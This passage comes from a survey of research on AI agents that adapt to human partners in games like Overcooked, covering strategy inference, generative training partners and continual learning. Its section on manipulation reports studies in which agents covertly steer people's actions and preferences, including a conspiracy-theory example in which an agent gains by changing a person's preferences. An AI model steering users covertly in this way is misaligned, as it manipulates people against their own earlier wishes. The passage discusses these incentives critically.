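KL is the same divergence as in the loss, here for z and p together. Parekh and Losey don't report its value, so this example assumes KL = 5. Suppose N = 40 rules, δ = 0.05 and the measured cost is 0.10. Then ln(2√40/0.05) ≈ 5.5, and the square root is √(10.5/80) ≈ 0.36. With 95% confidence, the robot's average cost with new partners is therefore at most 0.46. With 300 rules, this limit would fall to 0.24.

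The bound is loose when the robot's estimates of its partners are precise. If the encoder estimated all 20 numbers in z and p with σ = 0.1, KL would be at least 36. With N = 40, the margin would then be about 0.72, which is most of the scale from 0 to 1.

The bound applies only if new partners come from the same distribution as the old ones. If all 40 came from a factory where people copy the robot, the bound doesn't cover a factory where people avoid it. The four rules that people online suggested didn't meet this condition, and the robot performed worse with them. The bound also limits only the average loss, so a value of 0.10 could mean a small loss with everyone or complete failure with one person in ten.

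Another problem with the derivation is that RILI's KL term covers only z and p, although the encoders and the policy also learned from the same N partners. In the original theorem, the term covers everything the learner has fitted to its data. RILI's bound is therefore better read as an estimate than as a strict guarantee. In simulation, Parekh and Losey trained robots with 10, 20, 30 and 40 partners, tested them with 1,000 new ones from the same distribution, and found the actual cost below the bound each time.

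### Changes within an interaction

A cook may change plans halfway through a game, which LILI and RILI do not allow for. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, re-estimate the partner's strategy during the game from the agent's last few steps. They penalize each estimate's KL divergence from the previous estimate rather than from a standard normal. This discourages sudden jumps, so it suits gradual changes of plan better than abrupt ones.

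| Method | How it infers the strategy | Reaction rules it allows | When the strategy can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILI | From the last interaction | One for all partners | Between interactions |
| SILI | From the last interaction | One for all partners | Between interactions, in its main version |
| RILI | From the last interaction and the last four strategies | Many, with unannounced changes | Between interactions |
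| Hong and colleagues | From the last few steps | One, learned from recordings of people | At any step |

"Offline" means the agent learns from recordings, without practising with people or simulated partners. Hong and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked in two kitchens, with 20 games for each. Soups made only of tomatoes were worth double, but only one player in each pair knew this. The other knew just that they were missing some information.

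The trained agent then played with ten people. When a person headed for the onions, it stood in the way until they turned towards the tomatoes. The agent outscored agents that ignored the person's behaviour and agents that used a version of LILI. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the advantage came from changing what people did.

In another test, soups were worth double if the person delivered them. The agent put a plate on the counter beside the person, who dropped an onion and picked up the plate. Nobody in the recordings had used this trick. The agent had combined one player's habit of leaving plates on counters with another's habit of picking up whatever was close.

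### When steering becomes manipulation

The person with the onion did not choose to be steered. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) divides manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It notes that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, since its reward usually depends on their behaviour. LILI and RILI are designed to have this incentive.

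*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent that follows a person's changing preferences can have an incentive to change them. Its model keeps the person's preferences separate from the state of the world, and the agent's actions can change both. In one example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but afterwards he believes the theories and rates each further exposure at +100. An agent that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, although he would have objected at the start.

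They prove a general version for a person who can have one of two sets of preferences and can change permanently from the first to the second. If the agent can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, every optimal policy causes the change once the planning horizon is long enough. LILI and RILI also maximise reward over many interactions. The result applies to them most directly when z includes what the person wants and the reward depends on the person's satisfaction.

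Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such an agent, such as judging its actions by the person's initial preferences or by their final ones. Each objective either permits influence that people might not want or is so cautious that the agent may have to do nothing. The most cautious one allows only policies that the person would prefer to inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

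### Does a shared goal make steering safe?

A reasonable reply to this worry is that in a cooperative task, people decide what the task is, and if both partners want more soup, steering the person towards more soup helps them too. Carroll and colleagues themselves cite LILI and Hong and colleagues' work as cases where what counts as a good outcome is clear. In the corridor, a person nudged to the left has lost nothing they cared about.

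An agent can't avoid influencing its partner altogether, since even the robot that gave way in the experiments by Nikolaidis and colleagues changed how people behaved later. An agent without a model of its influence would still affect its partner but could not foresee how.

The reply holds only if the reward is really shared, and often it isn't. The tower robot got a bonus for the block it could reach most easily. If the person preferred another block, the robot gained at their expense. The algorithm, RILI, uses the same objective to build towers with people and to trap someone who is trying to escape, so it does not treat partners and opponents differently.

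Even when an agent and a person share a reward, the person may not know the goal. In the tower study by Parekh and colleagues, the robot had a target tower that participants never learned. The humans who controlled the goal were the researchers. In a workplace, the employer would usually control it, and workers can't object to a goal they haven't been told about.

The agent's goal may also be wrong. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent that misunderstands what people value will steer them towards the wrong thing. Steering can also hide the mistake. If a person keeps fetching onions because a guest can't eat tomatoes, their persistence is evidence that the agent's goal is wrong, and an agent that blocks the way to the onions removes that evidence.

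The defence is weakest when the person's preferences themselves change. If a robot persuades someone to prefer the dishwasher loaded the way that is easiest for the robot, their later satisfaction doesn't show that the change was good for them. SILI adds a different risk because it penalises every change in the partner's strategy, even when the partner finds a better way to do the job.

A designer can keep much of the benefit of prediction without rewarding long-term steering. The version of LILI that maximised only the current interaction's reward still predicted the partner's next strategy. In air hockey its average reward was 1.0 per shot, compared with 1.15 for full LILI, and in the driving simulations the two did equally well. Carroll and colleagues caution that a short horizon does not remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait, for instance, attracts clicks immediately and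 loses the user's trust only later. An agent that plans only to the end of the current game could still block the way to the onions.

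## Is a continuous strategy space better than a finite set?

LILI and RILI represent a partner's strategy as a point in a continuous space, while Bayesian policy reuse selects it from a finite list. A designer can use either representation to generate training partners, identify a new partner's strategy, or choose a response. A representation that works well for one of these tasks may work badly for another, and most experiments change how several of them are done at once.

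### The case for continuity

Suppose a person hands plates to a robot at a height of 120 cm, and over thirty shifts the height gradually drops to 90 cm. A robot that represents the strategy as a number can track the change and predict the next step, so after 112, 111 and 110 cm it can expect 109. A robot with only two types, "high" and "low", can't describe 105 cm well, and its labels don't show whether the height is rising or falling. The designer could add more types and make switches between neighbouring types more likely, but the types would then form a grid over the same continuous space.

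New people can also fall between known types. If one colleague hands over plates at 90 cm and another at 120 cm, a robot that has worked with both can probably cope with a third who hands them over at 105 cm. What the robot learns with each person helps with the others, because taking a plate at 100 cm is much like taking one at 102 cm.

A covering argument gives the number of prototypes a finite set needs. Suppose a strategy consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent copes as long as one of its stored prototypes is within 0.1 of the partner's strategy on every number. Each prototype covers an interval of length 0.2 on each number, so covering every strategy takes 5 prototypes when d = 1 and 5ᵈ in general.

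| Numbers in a strategy | Prototypes needed | Games per prototype, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 2.6 |
| 16 | About 150 billion | Almost none |

LILI represents a partner's strategy with eight numbers. With a million training games, an agent that learned a separate response to each prototype strategy would have fewer than three games per prototype. A single network that takes the eight numbers as input can learn from all the games.

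### What the count leaves out

The single network has this advantage only if similar strategies call for similar responses. If the right response changes unpredictably from one point to the next, the network needs as many examples as the list does. It also needs data before it can use the space. Tisnikar and colleagues point out that methods with latent parameters typically rely on earlier recordings to learn how those parameters relate to a partner's actions.

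The count is also the wrong measure when many partners share a best response. In the corridor, a partner's chance of keeping left can take infinitely many values, but "always left" or "always right" is a best response to each of them. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) builds a theory on this idea. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible teammate. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any member would leave some teammate without a best response. An agent that can identify its teammate and play every policy in such a set needs no other policies, however many kinds of teammate exist.

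The L-BRDiv algorithm looks for K pairs of policies, each a teammate and a response to it. It maximises the return of each pair while requiring that mixing members of different pairs always earns less by some margin. This prevents it from choosing several teammates who need the same response.

A minimum coverage set can still be very large. Rahman and colleagues note that in a finite world, the set of all policies without randomness is a finite coverage set. With Overcooked's six actions and only 100 situations, that set has 6¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10⁷⁸. When each small change in the partner requires a slightly different response, as with the height of a plate, the minimum coverage set is infinite. The covering argument then applies to responses as well as partners.

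Adding strategies to a finite set increases the computation needed more than the evidence needed. In the earlier fixed-share example, with one switch in 200 observations, the bound on tracking regret was 8.6 for two strategies. For 390,625 strategies it is about 34, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies. But the agent would have to make 390,625 predictions at every step and have a response to each strategy.

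### The case for a finite set

A short list of possible strategies lets the agent identify its partner quickly. If the corridor partner must be either "90% left" or "30% left", three or four encounters typically give odds of 20 to 1 for the right one. Estimating the partner's chance of keeping left to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 35 encounters for the first partner and about 80 for the second. That precision is useful only if the agent's response depends on it, and in the corridor the response depends only on which side the partner usually keeps to.

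A list also allows a ready response to every type, as in Bayesian policy reuse, and regret guarantees like that of fixed share.

The strongest reason to use a finite set is that some strategies are conventions, and there may be nothing useful between them. For example, an agent can easily pass a person who keeps left or a person who keeps right, but it gets in the way of both if it walks down the middle.

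The same problem affects beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be someone who always keeps left or someone who always keeps right. If it stores only the average, which is that the partner keeps left half the time, it can't distinguish this case from a partner who tosses a coin at each encounter. The difference matters because a single encounter reveals which side a consistent partner will keep to in future, but doesn't help predict the coin-tosser's next choice. An agent that stores a separate probability for each of the two consistent types can distinguish these cases.

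A continuous method can avoid this by tracking a whole distribution instead of an average. Sane and colleagues describe such an update for a continuous role z, in which the new belief in each z is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the observed action under z. Calculating it exactly requires an integral over the whole space, so they suggest approximations such as particles. Particles are weighted sample points, so this approximation also uses a finite set, although its points can move.

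### GAMMA: drawing training partners from a continuous space

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, use a continuous space to produce training partners. They argue that giving every strategy its own policy becomes impractical as tasks get more complex. Their method, GAMMA, starts from an ordinary pool of agents, such as eight self-play agents saved at three stages of training, and records 100,000 games between them. A variational autoencoder learns to compress a game into 16 numbers and to predict a player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. In each training game, GAMMA draws 16 numbers at random, and the decoder uses them to choose the partner's actions.

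Liang and colleagues compared GAMMA with training directly on the pool, using three kinds of pool and six Overcooked kitchens. When the test partner was a model of human play, GAMMA scored at least as well in every case. Its advantage was largest in the two kitchens with the most workable strategies. In one of these, Multi-strategy Counter, the best version of GAMMA trained without human data scored 88 with real people, compared with 64 for an agent trained directly on the same pool.

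A continuous space also lets the designer choose which region to sample partners from. With a few dozen recorded human games, GAMMA can centre its sampling on their average code, so the agent trains mostly with partners that play like people.

But sampling can't make up for a strategy missing from the pool. In Multi-strategy Counter, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, and a player who adds the wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. One of the pools, CoMeDi, contained no partners who used tomatoes. The partners that GAMMA generated after learning from that pool's games never used tomatoes either, and the agent trained with them did poorly with people.

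GAMMA is evidence that a continuous strategy space helps produce partners, but not that it helps track them. Its agent never receives the 16 numbers and must work out how to respond from its own memory. Liang and colleagues also tried an agent that did receive them. It learned faster and reached a higher score in one of two kitchens, but got worse as training continued. They attribute the decline to overfitting to the encoder.

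### TALENTS: a continuous space cut into clusters

TALENTS, from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, also learns a continuous space but makes its decisions with a finite list.

1. Agents from a population play one another, and the designer records the games.
2. A variational autoencoder learns from these games. Its encoder compresses a recent stretch of play, and its decoder predicts the player's next several actions.
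3. The K-means algorithm groups the codes around K centres. To choose K, the designer checks how much closer codes are to their own cluster than to the next one.
4. In each training game, TALENTS picks a cluster and draws a code from it, and the decoder plays the partner. The agent learns by reinforcement learning and knows which cluster its partner came from.
5. With a new partner, the decoder predicts the next action once for each cluster. Fixed share gives more weight to the clusters that predict well, and the agent responds to the one with the most weight.

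The cluster affects the agent in a simple way. The agent's network gives each high-level action, such as picking up a plate, a score f(o, a) that depends on the observation o. TALENTS then adds a learned amount for cluster c:

score of action a = f(o, a) + b_c(a)

The added amount is the same in every situation. It can make the agent more likely to fetch plates with one kind of partner, but it can't limit this change to times when the partner is busy. Each cluster therefore gets an adjusted version of one policy rather than a separate policy.

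The TALENTS paper compares its method with GAMMA and with a single best response to the population. The test partners were 12 unseen agents, each trained with its own extra rewards for certain events. The table shows the average over the paper's three training populations.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
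| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |

TALENTS scored higher than GAMMA in 11 of the 12 combinations of kitchen and population. The choice of population also mattered. In the Ring kitchen, when the training population was of the same kind as the test partners, the single best response scored 640, close to TALENTS at 648.

Both generative methods did worse than the single best response in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone. The paper suggests that many of the generated training partners were too unskilled to complete a dish, so the agent rarely earned a reward to learn from. TALENTS made this worse because its sampling favours partners with whom the agent does badly. GAMMA has no clusters and also did worse, so clustering can't be the whole explanation. The more likely cause is that a generator trained on mixed abilities produces many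 partners who aren't worth learning to work with.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, tested TALENTS with different populations. TALENTS again scored higher than GAMMA overall, 431 to 323, but lower in Forced Coordination, 28 to 41.

Both papers also tested a switch, halfway through a game, to a partner with different preferences. TALENTS kept adapting, while a version without the sharing step kept playing as if the first partner were still there and earned less in the second half. This shows that letting old evidence fade helps. It is only weak evidence on whether a continuous strategy space is better, because both versions used the same clusters.

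TALENTS offers some support for each representation because it uses both. Its continuous space supplies the partners and the predictions, while its finite list is used to identify the partner and select the response. It doesn't simply encode a new partner's play as a point in the space because, according to the paper, play at test time differs from play in training, especially with people, and the resulting codes can be unreliable. Liang and colleagues found instability when they gave their agent the code, which is consistent with this concern. RILI did respond well to a continuous code, but in simpler tasks, and its encoder kept learning as partners changed.

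The comparison with GAMMA doesn't settle the question either. TALENTS gives the agent an estimate of its partner and GAMMA doesn't, so its higher scores could come from having any estimate. A direct test would keep the autoencoder and training partners the same, and give one agent the partner's cluster and another the partner's position in the space.

### Clusters based on who works well together

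TALENTS puts partners in the same cluster if they act alike. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, group them by whether they work well together, which is closer to the idea of a coverage set. Their method, TBS, starts from a pool of pairs that trained together. For pairs A and B, it compares the scores after swapping partners with the scores before:

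similarity(A, B) = (score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of A₁ with A₂ + score of B₁ with B₂)

If each original pair scores 200 and the swapped pairs score 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400 = 0.7. An algorithm groups similar pairs into clusters and chooses the number of clusters. TBS then trains a separate specialist policy for each cluster.

To match a new partner to a cluster, TBS uses networks that predict what the partner intends to do next, such as picking up an onion from the pile. One network has learned from all clusters, and each of the others from a single cluster. TBS picks the cluster whose network's predictions have stayed closest to those of the general network, and plays that cluster's specialist.

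Ni and colleagues first show the benefit in a game with private codes. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob earns 1 point for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and gets nothing if he declines to guess. He learns the true number after each round. Two codes can share some letters, but a blend of two codes doesn't help Bob. A single best response did about as well as TBS when there were few training partners, but did worse when there were more.

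This was a failure of training, since a single policy with memory could do well. If the code is one-to-one, Bob can decline to guess at the first three unfamiliar letters, remember the answers, and infer the fourth. He then earns at least 13 of the 16 possible points, provided Alice always sends a letter. Ni and colleagues think training more easily finds a policy that plays acceptably with everyone, and tends to stop there.

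In Overcooked, TBS matched or beat the single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. Fixing the number of clusters at values from two to five made little difference, which suggests that a coarse division was enough for these partners. But the main experiments used only ten training agents, and the test partners came from the same procedure as those agents. In Counter Circuit, with pools of 5 to 75 agents, TBS gained more from a larger pool than the single best response did.

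CBPR, the method with meta-tasks, matched the actions of the partner's original teammate more often than TBS did, but TBS earned a higher average reward. Ni and colleagues did not test an agent with a continuous code, so their results support using specialists over a generalist but are not evidence that a finite list of strategies is better than a continuous space.

### CooT: no strategy code at all

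An agent can also respond to the record of past games without summarising it as a type or a point. Wang and colleagues presented this approach, CooT, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, which can use any part of a long input.

Wang and colleagues started with 36 simulated partners and a best-response policy trained for each. Every training example contains five complete games with one partner, a separate situation, and the action that the best response to that partner would take there. The transformer learns to predict this action. Because the situation does not follow on from the recorded games, the transformer has to infer from them how the partner plays and can't just continue the sequence.

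CooT's network weights never change. It starts with an empty record for each new partner, adds each game after it ends, and keeps only the five most recent.

Wang and colleagues compared CooT with several other methods, including Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), HSP-meta and PACE. HSP trains one policy with partners that have varied hidden preferences. HSP-meta adds an encoder that compresses recent games into a vector. PACE, from *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also compresses past games into a vector, but trains the vector by having a classifier predict which training partner the agent is facing. During training, the agent earns extra reward when the classifier assigns a high probability to the correct partner. This encourages the agent to seek situations that help identify its partner, for example by walking to where it can see what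 its partner is doing.

The table shows average returns per game with unseen simulated partners. The last column is for an agent that imitates the same best responses as CooT but sees only the current state.

| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | HSP-meta | PACE | Imitation without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 29.8 | 33.9 | 26.2 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
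| Counter Circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 113.2 | 124.1 | 108.8 |
| Bothway Coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 99.0 |
| Average | 68.8 | 56.2 | 40.2 | 36.0 | 50.8 |

CooT has the highest average, but almost three quarters of its lead over HSP comes from Bothway Coordination. Imitation without history scored 99 there, so the advantage probably comes from copying good responses rather than from adapting to the partner. The version of Coordination Ring with several recipes is better evidence for adaptation, because CooT scored 46 there and imitation without history scored 9.

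Wang and colleagues also tested a finite library in Coordination Ring. PLASTIC, an older method similar to Bayesian policy reuse, scored 19.4, about half of CooT's 38.3. The best responses to the training partners earned little with the test partners, so a method limited to known responses was unlikely to do well. In its first game with a new partner, CooT scored about the same as GAMMA in Coordination Ring (29.6 to 29.8) and higher in Counter Circuit (21.3 to 9.6). Over its first ten games in Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 41.1.

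### Partner swaps and old games

To test sudden change, Wang and colleagues had CooT play several games in Coordination Ring with one partner, then replaced that partner. They counted how many games CooT played with the new partner before it earned as much as it normally did with that partner. The "active" partner dislikes standing still, the "still" partner likes it, and the "dish-averse" partner avoids picking up dishes.

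| Partners | Games to recover, first to second | Games to recover, second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Active and still | 6 | 5 |
| Active and dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still and dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

Recovery took 3.67 games on average. After five games, however, CooT's record no longer contains any games with the old partner, so the recoveries that took five or six games don't show that CooT detected the change. The recoveries in one or two games are better evidence that it did. No other method was tested this way, so the test doesn't show whether adapting from raw history is faster than adapting from a latent code.

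CooT also adds a game to its record only when the game ends. If a partner switches strategy halfway through, CooT can detect the change only from the current state and a short history of recent states. TALENTS is better suited to such a switch because it updates its belief after every action.

A longer record did not always help. In Coordination Ring, CooT scored 33.9 with a record of one game, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues blame outdated information, but their test partners had fixed preferences and did not react to the agent, so old games still described them accurately. Only CooT's own play in those games had become outdated. A longer input may also be harder to learn from. The five-point drop is only a little larger than the variation between CooT's training runs in this kitchen (a standard deviation of 3.7), so it is weak evidence for any particular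 limit on record length. Old games could be more misleading with people, who do change.

### Does compressing history cause failures?

Wang and colleagues conclude that compressing history into a fixed code creates "failure modes that are difficult to overcome". They suggest that an encoder trained to reconstruct games gives every detail equal weight, even those that don't matter for coordination. The resulting codes may be noisy, which disturbs the agent's learning, and may be misleading when the agent meets unfamiliar partners.

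Some of their evidence fits this. Adding an encoder to HSP lowered its average from 56.2 to 40.2. Shuffling the individual steps of the games in CooT's record lowered its score in Coordination Ring from 37.5 to 29.4, but shuffling blocks of 20 steps did no harm. The order of events over short stretches is therefore useful, and some summaries lose it. The original PACE, for example, builds its vector from an average over all steps and games, which discards their order and gives an old game as much weight as a recent one.

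But comparing CooT with these baselines isn't a fair test of latent methods, because HSP-meta was trained by reinforcement learning, while CooT was trained to imitate policies that already knew their partners. Imitation without history also scored well above HSP-meta, at 50.8, and better memory can't explain that. So CooT's training method may explain much of its lead over HSP-meta.

The search for better settings was also narrow. Wang and colleagues tried seven versions of HSP-meta in one kitchen, varying the learning rate and the size of the encoder. The best version raised the score in that kitchen from 29.8 to 37.9 but lowered the average over all kitchens to 37.6, so they kept the original. They did not replace the reconstruction goal, which they suspect is the problem. A code trained to predict the partner's next action, or the best response to it, might do better. They built their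 version of PACE on HSP-meta, so its low score isn't independent evidence.

Results elsewhere don't show a general disadvantage for latent codes. With Biswas and colleagues' nested training, LILI and PACE did worse than an agent that relied on memory alone, but LIAMx, which also learns a representation of its partner, did better. A better test of the claim would be to train CooT twice on the same games and answers, once unchanged and once with the record compressed into a short code before the transformer sees the current situation.

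### Choosing a representation

A continuous space suits tasks in which a small change in the partner calls for a small change in the response, such as the height or timing of a handover. It also works better when the partner drifts steadily, because the agent can follow the drift and predict its path. GAMMA gives good evidence for using a continuous space to generate training partners, provided that the pool already contains every important strategy and the generated partners are competent.

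A finite set works better when a few incompatible conventions capture most of the important differences between partners and the agent must choose after only a few observations. It also suits strategy switches in the middle of a game, as in TALENTS. Its main weakness is that no stored response may work for a new partner, as PLASTIC's score illustrates.

Using raw history is attractive when the designer doesn't know which features of a partner matter and has many recorded games with good responses to copy. The agent also needs several games with the same partner. CooT's results in the kitchen with several recipes are promising, but they don't show that a good latent code would have done worse.

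Many tasks need more than one of these representations. In the corridor, the side a person chooses is a convention, while their distance from the wall can vary smoothly. An agent could keep a probability for each side and a running estimate of the person's distance from the wall on that side. If the person drifts towards the wall, the agent adjusts the distance estimate, and if they change sides, it raises the probability of the other side without moving its estimate through the middle of the corridor.

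## How can an agent learn from new partners without forgetting old ones?

An agent can adapt to a new partner without changing its network weights, as TALENTS and Wang and colleagues' CooT do. This protects what it has already learned, but limits it to responses its earlier training prepared it for. An agent that keeps training can learn completely new responses, but may forget old ones.

### Why training with one person erases another

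*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes catastrophic forgetting as the abrupt loss of an earlier task while a network learns the next one. It happens because both tasks use the same weights. Mixing the two tasks during training prevents it, but an agent can't practise with an earlier partner who is no longer available.

Suppose an agent in a corridor knows who is approaching. It adds a weight shared across all partners to a weight specific to that person, and keeps left if the sum is positive. It trains first with Anna, who keeps left, and then with Ben, who keeps right. Each update changes the shared weight and the weight of the person present by the same amount.

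| | Shared weight | Anna's weight | Ben's weight | Sum with Anna | Sum with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training with Anna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After plain training with Ben | −1.5 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −4 |
| After training with Ben, shared weight protected | 1 | 1 | −5 | 2 | −4 |

Plain training makes the agent walk into Anna the next time they meet, although she has not changed. Protecting the shared weight avoids this, but too much protection would stop the agent from learning anything new. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines plasticity as transferring knowledge to new tasks and stability as avoiding catastrophic forgetting.

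### Protecting important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), works in three steps:

1. The agent trains with partner A and saves its weights θ*.
2. It estimates how important each weight θᵢ was for A. The measure, Fᵢ, comes from the Fisher information matrix and indicates how sharply the loss (the error that training minimises) rises when that weight moves.
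3. It trains with partner B on B's loss plus a penalty:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, like a spring. λ scales the stiffness of all the springs, and Fᵢ makes some stiffer than others. In the corridor, Ben's weight has no effect when Anna is present, so its F is zero and training can change it freely. The shared weight does affect how the agent behaves with Anna, so the penalty pulls it back towards its old value.

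The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Learning from A gives a probability distribution over good weights, which becomes the prior for learning from B. EWC approximates this distribution with a bell curve centered on θ* that is narrower for more important weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with a penalty that resisted changes to all of a network's weights equally, using a series of image-recognition tasks. The equal penalty preserved much of the network's performance on the first task but left it too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned both. They also trained an agent on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game repeatedly. Each game was worth at most 1 point, awarded for human-level play. Without EWC, the agent's total score never reached 1, because it never learned more than one game at a time. With EWC, it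 learned several games.

EWC computes F at each task switch, so it needs a signal for when the task changes. The Atari agent detected switches much as RLCD does, by adding a new model when no existing one explained recent observations well. Giving it the correct task labels instead improved its score only modestly. Partners are probably harder to tell apart than Atari games, which look different on screen, because two cooks in the same kitchen may differ only in what they do.

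EWC also requires a set of weights that works for both partners. If the corridor agent had only the shared weight and didn't know who was approaching, no value of that weight would suit both Anna and Ben. A stronger penalty for changing the weight would then only favour Anna over Ben.

*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) measures importance without using the loss. As *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) explains, this method (MAS) averages how strongly the network's outputs respond to a small change in each weight:

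importance of θᵢ = average of |∂output/∂θᵢ|

*Memory Aware Synapses* estimates how important each of a network's weights is without using rewards or correct answers, so an agent could update these estimates while it works with someone. The paper argues that a network of limited size can't preserve everything, and that forgetting should depend on how often the network uses a piece of knowledge. By that rule, an agent would protect what it knows about a daily colleague more than what it knows about a visitor.

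According to *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (2021), a later version of MAS uses peaks in the loss to detect changes in the data, so no one has to specify when they happen. It computes importance only when the loss has levelled off. A sudden change of partner would probably cause such a peak, but slow drift might not.

### Replaying old experience

CLEAR, from *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), stores past experience and mixes it with new experience during training. It also penalises the current policy for departing from the agent's earlier behaviour in the stored situations. CLEAR needs no information about which task is active or when a task ends. It worked about as well when storage for past experience was severely limited.

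Replay can fail when partners follow different conventions. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) points out that a replay memory may then contain the same state and action with different rewards. For example, a step to the left might be rewarded in an old encounter with Anna but not in a new one with Ben. Unless the input also includes the partner's identity or recent moves, the network can learn only a compromise between the two rewards.

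### Separate output heads

An agent can also have a separate output layer, or head, for each partner. All heads use the same earlier layers, which process what the agent observes. Learning one partner's convention then doesn't overwrite the output weights for an opposite convention, but the agent has to pick the right head.

| Method | What it stores | What it must know in training | What it must know when an old partner returns |
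|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old weights and their importance | When the partner changes | Who it is, if conventions conflict |
| MAS | Old weights and accumulated importance | When the partner changes, or peaks in the loss | Who it is, if conventions conflict |
| CLEAR | Past experience | Nothing about changes | Who it is, if conventions conflict |
| Separate heads | An output layer per partner | When the partner changes | Which head fits |

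### Eight partners in a row

In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) trained an Overcooked agent with eight partners in a fixed order, for 100 million steps each. The first three came from a method that produces partners who play well with their own teammates but badly with each other's. The fourth was a planner meant to resemble a person. Of the other four, one handled only onions, one handled only plates, one moved at random and one followed a static script. None of the partners learned during the experiment.

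The experiments used four of the standard kitchens: Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The score is the average number of soups delivered with all eight partners at the end of training, scaled so that 1 matches the best a cook could do alone. Forgetting is the share of its score with each partner that the agent later loses, with early losses counting more.

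| Method | Score | Forgetting | Effect of separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (plain continued training) | Lower, with hardly any soup in Coordination Ring | Sharp at each change of partner | None, or slightly harmful |
| Online EWC and Online MAS | Higher, with the largest lead in Coordination Ring | Much less | Better score and retention, especially in harder kitchens |

In Coordination Ring, all three methods learned about equally well, reaching similar peak scores while training with each partner, but they differed in how much they remembered. With Online EWC and Online MAS, scores with the earliest partners stayed near or above 1 long after training with them had ended. Retention weakened somewhat towards the end of the sequence. The experiment used only one order of partners, so it can't show whether this was because the sequence was long or because the last partners were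 the least cooperative.

Tomilin and colleagues explain that separate heads help only if something also protects the shared layers. Fine-tuning on each new partner changes those layers, so the old heads no longer receive the inputs they were trained on.

The "online" methods keep one running estimate of importance, in which older partners gradually count for less. For Online EWC, the estimate after partner k is

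F_online(k) = γ F_online(k−1) + F_k, with γ between 0 and 1

With γ = 0.9, a partner's influence falls to about 12% after 20 more partners, which frees weights for new learning. In a separate test with changing kitchens instead of partners, ordinary EWC scored 1.60 over 10 kitchens but 0.23 over 100, because the accumulated penalties kept the network's weights from changing. Online EWC scored 1.55 over 10 kitchens and 1.45 over 100.

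A team's score can also stay stable while the way it works together changes. In other tests with changing kitchens, Tomilin and colleagues measured how differently two trained agents behaved, to indicate how they divided the work. In the easiest kitchens, Online EWC had a forgetting value of 0.06 for soup deliveries but 0.28 for this measure. A returning human partner might notice such a change even if the agent still delivered as many soups.

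In the partner experiment, the agent is always told which partner it has, so remembering is easier than it would be in a workplace. The experiment tests whether the agent can retain its response to each partner, but not whether it can identify the partner.

### How much experience can a person supply?

Simulating the 100 million steps in *MEAL* takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor. At five steps per second, playing that many with one person would take about 5,600 hours, or almost three years of full-time play. The 15 one-minute games in Li and colleagues' study would give only 4,500 steps at the same rate. A designer can therefore use this kind of training to prepare an agent for many simulated partners, but not to teach it about a new colleague.

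Hanabi, a cooperative card game, shows a similar gap. Players see everyone's cards except their own, can give only a limited number of hints, and score up to 25 points together. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, measured how quickly trained agents adapt to unfamiliar partners. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points lost over T games:

regret = T C* − expected sum of the scores in games 1 to T

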